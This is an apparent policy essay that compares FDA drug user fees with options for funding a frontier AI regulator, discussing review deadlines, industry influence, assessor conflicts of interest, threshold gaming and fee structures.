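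Other researchers have counted reports of side effects, which are far more common than withdrawals. In *The risk we bear*, Olson (2008) studied 310 drugs that the FDA approved from 1990 to 2001. A review 10 months shorter was associated with 12% more reports of serious reactions and 11% more reported deaths in the first two years, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by AHRQ, the federal agency that helped fund the study. The average drug had 57 reported deaths over those two years, so 11% is about six more per drug.

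Grabowski and Wang, in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, found no significant link in a similar sample of 293 drugs. They thought Olson's earlier papers had gone wrong by leaving out whether a drug carried a black-box warning from the start, which shows that the FDA already knew about a serious risk, and how long the drug had been on sale abroad. A drug that reached the United States a year after its first launch elsewhere had about 20 fewer serious reactions a year, presumably because American regulators had learned from foreign patients' experience.

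This explanation doesn't settle the disagreement, because Olson's 2008 study adjusted for both and still found a link. The two samples also differ. Grabowski and Wang included biological drugs, and only 18% of their observations came from drugs submitted before the fee program, so they had fewer slow reviews to compare with fast ones.

Their results are also closer to Olson's than their conclusions suggest. They preferred a model in which cutting a review from 12 months to 6 has the same effect as cutting it from 24 to 12. When they gave every month equal weight, a review 10 months shorter was associated with about 10% more reported deaths, a statistically significant result and nearly the same as Olson's 11%. They suspected that a few unusual drugs had caused this result.

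Neither study can rule out that riskier drugs get faster reviews. The FDA speeds up reviews of drugs for cancer and AIDS, whose patients are already very ill. In Grabowski and Wang's results, a priority drug had about 57 more serious reactions a year than an otherwise similar standard one. Researchers can adjust for priority status, but not for everything a reviewer knew about the patients. I think the evidence suggests that faster reviews slightly reduce safety, but for an effective drug, that harm could easily be smaller than the benefit of getting it 10 months sooner.

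### Approvals just before the deadline

Deadlines changed when the FDA made decisions. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) calculated the monthly chance of approval for drugs still under review. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, that chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen by more than 90%. Drugs submitted before 1992 showed no such peak. For standard drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the deadline did, which is strong evidence that the deadline caused the peak.

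The evidence that these last-minute approvals were less safe is more contested. Daniel Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn first reported the safety difference in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. The FDA found errors in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures that summer. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of 88 drugs approved shortly before a deadline (about 13) later received a black-box warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5% of 226 others (about 11). If only four of the 13 were misclassified, the first rate would drop to about 10%.

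The 2012 study covered more years and 337 drugs. For drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times as high and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that reviewers short of time neglected the last stage of the review, when they decide what a drug's label will say and how to manage its risks.

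Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the study still contained clear errors and ignored obvious differences between the drugs. With corrected data and more adjustments, they found the link neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, so the agency had an interest in the answer, but the small number of withdrawals makes the objection plausible. The pattern could also have an innocent explanation, since reviewers may approve the clearest cases early and need all the available time for drugs with more worrying evidence.

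The deadline effect could be real even if the overall withdrawal rate did not change. The fees paid for more reviewers, who may have caught problems in most drugs, but the deadlines may have made them miss problems in the drugs they finished just before a deadline. A regulator could keep the fees and soften the deadlines, for example by letting reviewers extend a difficult case by 60 days without counting it as late, if they gave a reason and did this for no more than a fixed share of applications.

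### An agency that industry pays for

Fees have grown from a supplement into the main source of money for the FDA's drug review. They paid about half the cost in the mid-2000s and more than 60% in fiscal 2014, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills (2014), a publication of the consumer group Public Citizen. They now fund roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the agency's work on human drugs, including generics.

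Critics argue that an agency so dependent on companies' fees will start to treat the companies as customers. Michael Carome of Public Citizen told POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, that the fee system had "tilted the agency more towards protecting the interests of industry". David Kessler, who ran the FDA when the fees began, thought they had strengthened it on balance but warned of "subtle biases".

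The FDA's defenders reply that no company can buy an approval. An applicant pays when it submits a drug and gets nothing back if the FDA refuses it. Approving more drugs doesn't bring in more money, because the FDA collects a fixed total. Research on side effects offers this defense some support. After accounting for review speed, Olson found little connection between the fees themselves and adverse reactions, and Grabowski and Wang found no general increase in risk after the law.

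Industry's influence over how the FDA spends the money is easier to show. Companies wanted faster reviews, and the FDA could spend the early fees on little else. Public Citizen complained in the 1990s that the FDA couldn't use them to hire people to monitor side effects, even as more new drugs came on the market. The National Academies later found that the FDA had used its added staff largely to shorten reviews. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) noted concerns that the fee program was straining reviewers and drawing resources from other FDA work, such as medical devices and food safety.

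Congress partly corrected this when it renewed the fee program in 2007, three years after Vioxx was withdrawn. The renewal let the FDA spend fees on safety throughout a drug's life, according to the agency's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Performance Reports*. Congress also gave the FDA power to order new studies and label changes after approval. This supports the argument that elected officials set the terms, since they used a renewal to impose duties on the companies that pay the fees.

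Industry has a privileged place in the negotiations over the FDA's drug fees, including the latest round. The FDA must publish minutes and consult patient and consumer groups, but it holds the main talks with the drug companies' trade associations. Congress can rewrite the agreement, but the fees may lapse if it rejects the agreement late in the process.

Full tax funding would remove this source of influence, but Congress might then underfund the agency, as it did before 1992. A less drastic remedy would be for Congress to keep the fees but give patient groups and independent safety experts the same access to the negotiations as the companies, and reserve part of the revenue for work that applicants would never ask for.

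### The price of a day's delay

Companies sometimes pay openly for a faster review by buying a priority review voucher from the company that earned it. In 2025 Abeona Therapeutics sold a voucher for $155 million and Bavarian Nordic sold one for $160 million. The record price is $350 million, which AbbVie paid in 2015. A newer type of voucher, which promises a decision within two months, can't be sold.

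A voucher shortens the FDA's target from 10 months to 6. The buyer of a $160 million voucher therefore pays:

$160 million ÷ 4 months = $40 million a month, or about $1.3 million a day

This is four times the FDA's estimate from around 1992, before adjusting for inflation, but it doesn't apply to an average drug, because the companies that buy vouchers are usually those with the most to gain. The price also depends on how many vouchers are for sale, and buyers pay less because the FDA might refuse their drug or miss its target.

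Some of what companies pay for when they buy a priority review voucher has no value to patients. Regeneron and Sanofi bought one for $67.5 million in 2014 and used it for a cholesterol drug, which the FDA approved about a month before a very similar one from Amgen. Being first helped the two companies win sales from Amgen, but patients got that type of drug only about a month earlier. In other cases, the voucher's price leaves out most of the benefit to patients, because a company can't charge for everything a good drug does for them.

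Nobody trades vouchers for AI models, but a developer's revenue gives a rough idea of the most a delay could cost it. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, as Fortune reported from a securities filing:

$17 billion ÷ 92 days ≈ $185 million a day

One delayed model would normally cost far less than this. Anthropic would go on selling its existing models while the new one was under review, and many customers would wait instead of leaving. Revenue also isn't profit, since the company has to pay for the computing power that serves those customers. Suppose a new model would raise revenue by 20%, and half of the increase would be left after extra costs. Each day of delay would then cost:

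$185 million × 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ $18.5 million

That is close to the $13.7 million a day implied by the earlier example of a developer expecting to earn $5 billion from a model in a year. The true cost could be higher if a rival released a better model during the review and kept the customers it won. In an extreme case, it could exceed $185 million a day, because a very successful model might more than double the company's revenue. These figures exclude users' losses from waiting and the public's gain if the review uncovers a serious danger.

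### What CAISI can afford

CAISI's budget is about $15 million a year. Drug companies pay the FDA roughly 100 times as much in fees. Third Way wants Congress to authorize at least $100 million a year for CAISI, and notes that the America First Policy Institute and the original draft of the Great American AI Act called for the same amount. Third Way considers the money necessary even if private assessors do most of the testing, because CAISI would still need to develop and maintain the safety procedures. Britain's AI Security Institute, which does similar work, has had about £66 million a year, or close to $90 million.

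The NRC's costs give a sense of what these sums would buy. Its standard rate of $337 an hour, which includes overhead, comes to about $500,000 a year for each member of its direct staff. At that price:

| | $15 million | $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Direct staff | 30 | 200 |
| Staff-years per model, at 15 models a year | 2 | 13 |

Fifteen is about the number of models that Kumar and Manning expected each year to come within a factor of ten of the largest training run. By comparison, the NRC's estimate for TerraPower's construction permit comes to 18 staff-years. CAISI has other duties, such as developing standards, so it couldn't spend its whole budget on reviews.

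Published figures on the cost of testing a model mostly cover the cheapest part, running automated benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, spent $2,767 running OpenAI's o1 through seven benchmarks in early 2025. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares models on longer tasks, spent about $40,000 that year on more than 21,000 attempts by nine models, or roughly $4,400 per model. An agency with $15 million could afford thousands of tests like these.

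Thorough testing costs much more because it needs specialists. They have to build realistic attacks, try different ways of drawing out a model's abilities and read what it did. To find out whether a model helps amateurs do dangerous laboratory work, testers may also need a trial with human volunteers. Suppose each model needs ten specialists for three months, at the NRC's full cost, plus $500,000 for a trial and $250,000 for computing:

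10 × $125,000 + $500,000 + $250,000 = $2 million

Testing fifteen models would cost $30 million a year, twice CAISI's budget. If each developer also made one major update that needed the same tests, the total would be $60 million. These are rough assumptions, and a team that could reuse its tests would spend less. But based on them, $100 million seems a reasonable budget for an agency that has to test every frontier model and do its other work.

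The extra $85 million a year would be worth paying for speed alone. Spread over 15 models, it comes to about $5.7 million each. The developer that loses $13.7 million a day would recover that amount if its review were about 10 hours shorter. Many developers would earn less from a model, but even one losing a tenth as much would recover it if the review were a little over four days shorter.

Suppose CAISI remained understaffed and could properly test only 10 of the 15 models it received each year. If developers needed its approval, a model submitted after two years would join a queue of 10 and wait a year. A drug company with a decade left on its patent can survive that delay, but a frontier model might be obsolete by the end of it, so the slow review would amount to a refusal. If developers could instead release their models once a deadline passed, five models a year would go on sale without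 a proper test.

More money would take time to fix this. When GAO examined the FDA's review times after the 1992 law, it warned that the law's full effects might take several years to appear, because the agency needed time to collect fees and to hire and train reviewers. An AI regulator funded entirely by application fees would have the same problem in its first year, because it would need experienced testers before any developer had paid. Congress would have to provide the starting money from taxes, or lend it and recover it from later fees.

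## Fee proposals for frontier AI, and how the fee depends on the threshold

Few proposals for regulating frontier AI specify a fee amount. Most would leave the amount to the regulator or cap it at the regulator's costs. What a developer pays would then depend on how much testing the regulator does itself and on how many developers share the cost, which depends on the threshold.

### Who would pay, and for what

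The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill would have charged developers for permit applications but set no amounts. It had exemptions for research, open-source and fast-track applications, as well as support for small businesses. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a fee "large enough that it matters" would be "an outrageous fee". The agency would have been costly to run, since it could pay many of its staff 150% of normal base pay.

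The open-source exemption is the hardest of these to defend. An open model probably takes more of the testers' time than a closed one, because they have to consider how other people might modify it. Its developer may also be as rich as Meta. An exemption based on the developer's budget would protect small open-source projects without exempting large companies.

In April 2025 the Center for AI Policy published a new bill and an estimate of its cost. The bill would base permits on independent private audits, which developers would presumably pay for. That would reduce the agency's budget, but developers could still pay as much as before.

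In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, proposes a licensing agency that "could be funded through fees" on the companies it regulates, as the FDA is. The proposal doesn't specify fee amounts. ControlAI expects fee funding to make the agency act promptly, but the FDA became faster because its fees came with more reviewers and with deadlines.

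The ControlAI plan would also charge fees to an unusually wide range of organizations. It would license developers training models above 10^25 FLOP, companies that build applications on licensed models, and data centers that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second, which about 100 H100 chips can do at peak speed. A fee that is small for a frontier developer could bankrupt many of the application companies.

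An early version of California's SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology. The division could have charged fees, including one for each safety certification a developer filed, up to the reasonable cost of its work. Legislators removed the division from the bill in August 2024. New York's amended RAISE Act gives oversight to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That department already divides its costs among the banks and insurers it supervises, and the amended act appears to let it charge large frontier developers in the same way.

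In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a regulator like FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American brokerage firms. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, said the regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission and its funding was still unclear. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, had proposed a similar body that week and wanted industry to pay for its staff and computing power. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the administration had drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory body.

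FINRA bases its members' fees partly on their income, staff numbers and trading. It has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk angering most of them. A frontier AI body with five members might get a fifth of its budget from each. Compulsory dues would stop a member from withholding money after a bad report, but five companies could easily agree to press for a smaller budget or a friendlier board.

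The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives contains one fee, for the annual registration it would require of large developers. They would have to list their offices, contacts and main owners, and could not develop or operate a frontier model until they had filed and paid. The fee would cover only the cost of running the registry. If that took two officials at $500,000 each, including overhead, and ten companies registered, each company would owe $100,000 a year. The late-payment penalty of $10,000 a day would exceed that fee after ten days.

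The July text has no fee for the Commerce Department's more expensive work, such as licensing private assessors, reading incident reports and investigating a model before suspending it. Taxpayers would pay for this work. The text also sets no price or payment terms for the assessors.

The three newer proposals would need different amounts of public money. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Hashim and colleagues, and the evaluators' salaries would have to come from taxes or a charge on developers. Under the other two bills, the Commerce Department would still have to supervise private assessors and, under MONITOR, decide whether to approve each model.

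### When developers pay their own assessors

Under the July text, a very large developer chooses its own licensed assessor (IVO). An IVO that criticizes its client may therefore lose the contract, while a lenient one may attract more business.

Bond ratings show that this conflict can affect results. Moody's began charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970, but Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that while only Moody's charged companies, it gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's to the same bonds. Once Standard & Poor's also began charging companies, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

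Suppose an IVO makes $4 million a year in profit from each client and usually keeps a client for five years, so that each client is worth $20 million. It finds a serious flaw in one client's safeguards. If it reports the flaw, there is a 50% chance that the client will replace it, for an expected loss of $10 million. If it plays the flaw down and the truth comes out, it loses its licence and all its clients. Leniency then pays whenever the chance of exposure is below these levels:

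| Clients the IVO has | Value of its licence | Leniency pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | 50% |
| 2 | $40 million | 25% |
| 5 | $100 million | 10% |

An IVO with more clients has more reason to be honest, but only about five companies would need one. If three IVOs shared those companies, each would have one or two clients. This weakens the case for "a competitive market of independent verifiers", which Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes the IVO model, called for in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Competition may improve IVOs' methods and lower their prices, but it also lets a developer switch to another IVO after a bad report.

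The July text contains several safeguards against this. An IVO can get a license from the government only if it has shown that it is independent of the AI industry, and it must disclose its sources of funding. The IVO must send the final version of each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't demand changes before the government sees it. A senior member of the IVO must certify that the report is accurate and that the IVO has no conflicts of interest. The government can also order another assessment to check the findings, and GAO would report every year on whether IVOs were independent.

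The most useful protection is that an IVO loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives an IVO a strong reason to put its doubts in writing.

Other parts of the bill weaken these incentives. Large developers must also hire an auditor each year to check that they follow their own safety frameworks, and the bill forbids them to tie the auditor's pay to the result. It does not repeat that ban for IVOs, although the Commerce Department could add one by regulation. It also does not stop a developer from changing IVOs after a critical report. After a catastrophe, victims can sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, not carelessness, and they must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

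An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better arrangement. Plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when 59% actually did. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants, paid them a fixed amount from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under these rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

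The researchers introduced most of these changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered most. Measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether an AI model's safeguards are adequate, and rechecking an IVO's opinion would often produce a second opinion instead of a correct answer. Still, the conflict of interest is the same, and Congress could copy the experiment's main features. Each very large developer would pay into a fund, and the Commerce Department would assign it an IVO at a fixed rate for three years. The developer couldn't dismiss the IVO during that term or choose its successor. In the example above, this would remove the $10 million incentive to be lenient.

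Assignment would let officials punish a company they disliked by sending it a hostile assessor. Choosing at random from all qualified IVOs would reduce this risk, although with three IVOs and five developers there would be few to choose from. Once the government assigns the work, sets the price and checks the results, private assessors also begin to look like government contractors. The Institute for Security and Technology wants policymakers to decide which route to build and fund. With so few developers, I think the case for private assessors depends largely on whether they can hire experts the government can't.

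### Sharing a budget

Suppose an AI regulator needs $100 million a year, the amount Third Way wants for CAISI, and charges developers for all of it. Five developers sharing the cost equally would each pay $20 million. If lawmakers lowered the threshold to cover 25 developers, each would pay $4 million.

The second figure is too low because the regulator also has to review the additional developers' models. At the earlier estimate of $2 million to test one model thoroughly, 20 more developers with one model each would add $40 million. The total would then be $140 million, or $5.6 million per developer.

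The next table extends this to 100 developers and compares the fee with the spending of a developer that just crosses the threshold. The first two rows use the spending tests for the two upper tiers of the July FRONTIER text, converted to a yearly average. The last row uses the computing cost of one training run at the 2024 model bill's threshold of 10^24 FLOP. The numbers of developers are illustrative.

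| Developers paying | Regulator's yearly cost | Fee for each | Spending of a developer just over the line | Fee as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $100 million | $20 million | $3.3 billion | 0.6% |
| 25 | $140 million | $5.6 million | $333 million | 1.7% |
| 100 | $290 million | $2.9 million | $1.4 million | 207% |

Lowering the threshold reduces the fee but makes it harder for the smallest payers to afford. It also nearly triples the regulator's budget by the last row of the table. The $20 million fee is acceptable by Mowshowitz's test, while the $2.9 million fee is outrageous. At its average rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would have taken in $20 million in under three hours.

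Congress has good reason to set different thresholds for review and for payment. A regulator might need to examine a cheap model because it could help someone build a biological weapon, but its developer need not pay for the regulator's offices and research. Congress could have the largest companies pay those general costs and charge small developers a reduced fee, or nothing, for their own reviews.

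A high payment threshold makes the regulator dependent on a few companies. If one of the five developers fell below the threshold, the regulator would save $6 million by no longer doing that developer's three reviews a year, but the other four would have to pay $23.5 million each. A reserve like the FDA's would give the regulator time to adjust.

### Why companies stay just below a line

When the full fee applies as soon as a developer reaches a threshold, a developer just above it can save money by scaling back to just below it. The top FRONTIER tier starts at $10 billion of spending over three years, or about $3.33 billion a year. If a $20 million annual fee started at the same point, a developer that planned to spend $3.4 billion a year and expected to earn back $1.20 for each dollar could avoid the fee by cutting its annual spending by $70 million. It would lose $14 million in profit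 but save $20 million in fees.

At that rate of return, the fee makes it worthwhile to cut spending by up to $100 million a year to stay below a threshold. This is only 3% of the top tier's threshold, so few developers would be close enough to try. It is 30% of the middle tier's threshold, which works out to $333 million a year. The incentive would be larger if other costs began at the same threshold. A very large developer must also pay for an IVO, and if that cost another $20 million a year, the reward for staying below the threshold would double.

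Companies respond to thresholds of this kind. Many French labor rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found that far more firms had 49 employees than 50. The FDA's generic drug fee jumps at a company's twentieth approval, which creates a similar incentive to stop at 19.

The spending tests in the July text are fairly hard to manipulate because they cover 36 months and include affiliates. A developer couldn't escape them by paying one large bill a month late every year. Compute thresholds are easier to avoid. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP could make it 5% smaller, save about $7 million in chip time and still get an almost equally capable model. It would then avoid both review and any fee that starts at 10^26.

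A fee matters more when the same threshold decides who pays and who needs approval, because a developer that shrinks a training run to avoid the fee may also keep the regulator from ever reviewing the model. If a levy is based only on spending, a developer that spends less to avoid it reduces government revenue.

### Levies, sliding scales and charges per review

A sliding scale removes the jump by charging only for spending above the threshold, the way income tax brackets work. The table compares this with other ways of raising $100 million from five developers. The regulator spends $2 million on each of 15 model reviews a year and the other $70 million on research, standards and general costs. The mixed system charges $2 million for each review and raises the rest through the sliding scale.

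| Yearly AI spending | Models reviewed | Equal annual levy | Charge per review | Levy on spending above $1 billion | Mixed system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 billion | 2 | $20 million | $13.3 million | $53.7 million | $41.6 million |
| $6 billion | 6 | $20 million | $40.0 million | $24.4 million | $29.1 million |
| $4 billion | 3 | $20 million | $20.0 million | $14.6 million | $16.2 million |
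| $2.5 billion | 3 | $20 million | $20.0 million | $7.3 million | $11.1 million |
| $0.5 billion | 1 | $20 million | $6.7 million | $0 | $2.0 million |

An equal levy is the simplest option and gives the regulator a steady income. But the smallest developer pays 4% of its spending, while the largest pays less than 0.2%.

If the regulator recovers all its costs through review fees, the second developer pays three times as much as the largest developer because it releases more models. It could save $6.7 million by combining two releases into one. The regulator's income would also be unstable. If the number of reviews fell from 15 to 10, its income would drop by $33 million but its costs by only $10 million.

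The sliding levy is about 0.49% of spending above $1 billion. A developer that spent $10 million more than this threshold would owe about $49,000, so it would have almost no reason to keep its spending below the threshold. The levy also gives the regulator a fairly steady income. However, a developer pays no extra fee to submit another application, even for a model with little chance of passing. Small developers that owe no levy could use a large share of the reviewers' time.

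The mixed system seems best to me. Developers pay for the reviewer time they use, and the largest companies bear most of the fixed costs. The FDA's drug fees have a similar structure, but the mixed system would raise 30% of the money from reviews instead of 20%. A regulator could waive the $2 million charge for developers with small budgets at little cost to the others.

A levy on spending requires an accurate measure of spending. Under the July FRONTIER definition, which counts safety spending, a developer would owe an extra $490,000 for every $100 million it spent on safety tests. Excluding safety work would avoid this, but companies would call as much of their research safety work as possible. I would still count safety spending, because the charge is too small to discourage anyone from testing.

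### New versions and fine-tuned models

If a fee is charged for each review, the total a developer pays depends on what counts as a new model. Under the 2024 model bill, a developer that substantially changed a high-concern system would have had to apply for new permits. The deployment permit covered a specific set of users, so a substantial change in the user base would also have required a new application.

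If each permit cost $500,000, the four permits for the original model would cost $2 million. Six substantial updates in a year, each needing new permits for training, weights and deployment, would add $9 million. Mowshowitz also found it unclear what counted as a new feature. On one reading, adding a button to the interface might have required a new training permit, while making the model more efficient might not have.

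ControlAI proposes automatic approval for submissions that are similar to one already licensed and have no significant increase in capability. The fee for such an update could be close to zero. Someone would still have to check that the new version was similar, since a developer could save time and money by describing a major upgrade as a minor one.

The July FRONTIER text charges the registration fee per developer, so releasing a new version of a model would not increase it. The developer would have to publish a new transparency report if it made a "substantial modification", such as releasing the model's weights or adding a feature that called for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The government could also order a special assessment afterward, which the developer would presumably pay for. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to write criteria for substantial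 modifications, and those criteria might affect developers' costs more than the registration fee does.

The FDA has a useful precedent in its fees for changes to high-risk medical devices. The company pays a share of the full application fee that depends on the kind of change. Applying the same shares to a $2 million review of an AI model gives:

| Change to an approved device | Share of the full fee | Equivalent for an AI model |
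|---|---|---|
| Major change that needs substantial new clinical data | 80% | $1.6 million |
| Significant change to the design or software | 15% | $300,000 |
| Minor change | 7% | $140,000 |
| Change to the manufacturing method | 1.6% | $32,000 |

A developer that releases one new model, one major upgrade, four significant changes and 20 minor ones in a year would pay $7.6 million on this scale. If every version needed a full review at the full price, the developer would pay $52 million, and the regulator would have to do 26 full reviews for one company.

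A discount for small changes creates a new threshold for developers to stay below. A developer could avoid a thorough review by dividing a major upgrade into a dozen minor ones, for a total of $1.7 million, slightly more than the fee for the major upgrade. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one it fully reviewed. For example, it could require a full review once all the changes since then had together used a third as much computing as the original training run, the fraction the European Commission uses for companies that modify other developers' models. If each update used 3% of the original amount, the twelfth would trigger a full review. The regulator would also need to test for new abilities, because a small amount of training can sometimes add a dangerous one.

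Charging companies that fine-tune somebody else's model would become unmanageable. If 10,000 companies each adapted an approved model, they would owe $320 million in total even at the lowest fee in the table. That is more than three times the regulator's budget, and the regulator would also have 10,000 more submissions to examine. It would be much cheaper to test in advance how easily fine-tuning could make the original model dangerous, and to include the cost in the original developer's fee. A company that adapted the model would then need its own review only if it used a lot of computing power or removed the safeguards the approval depended on.
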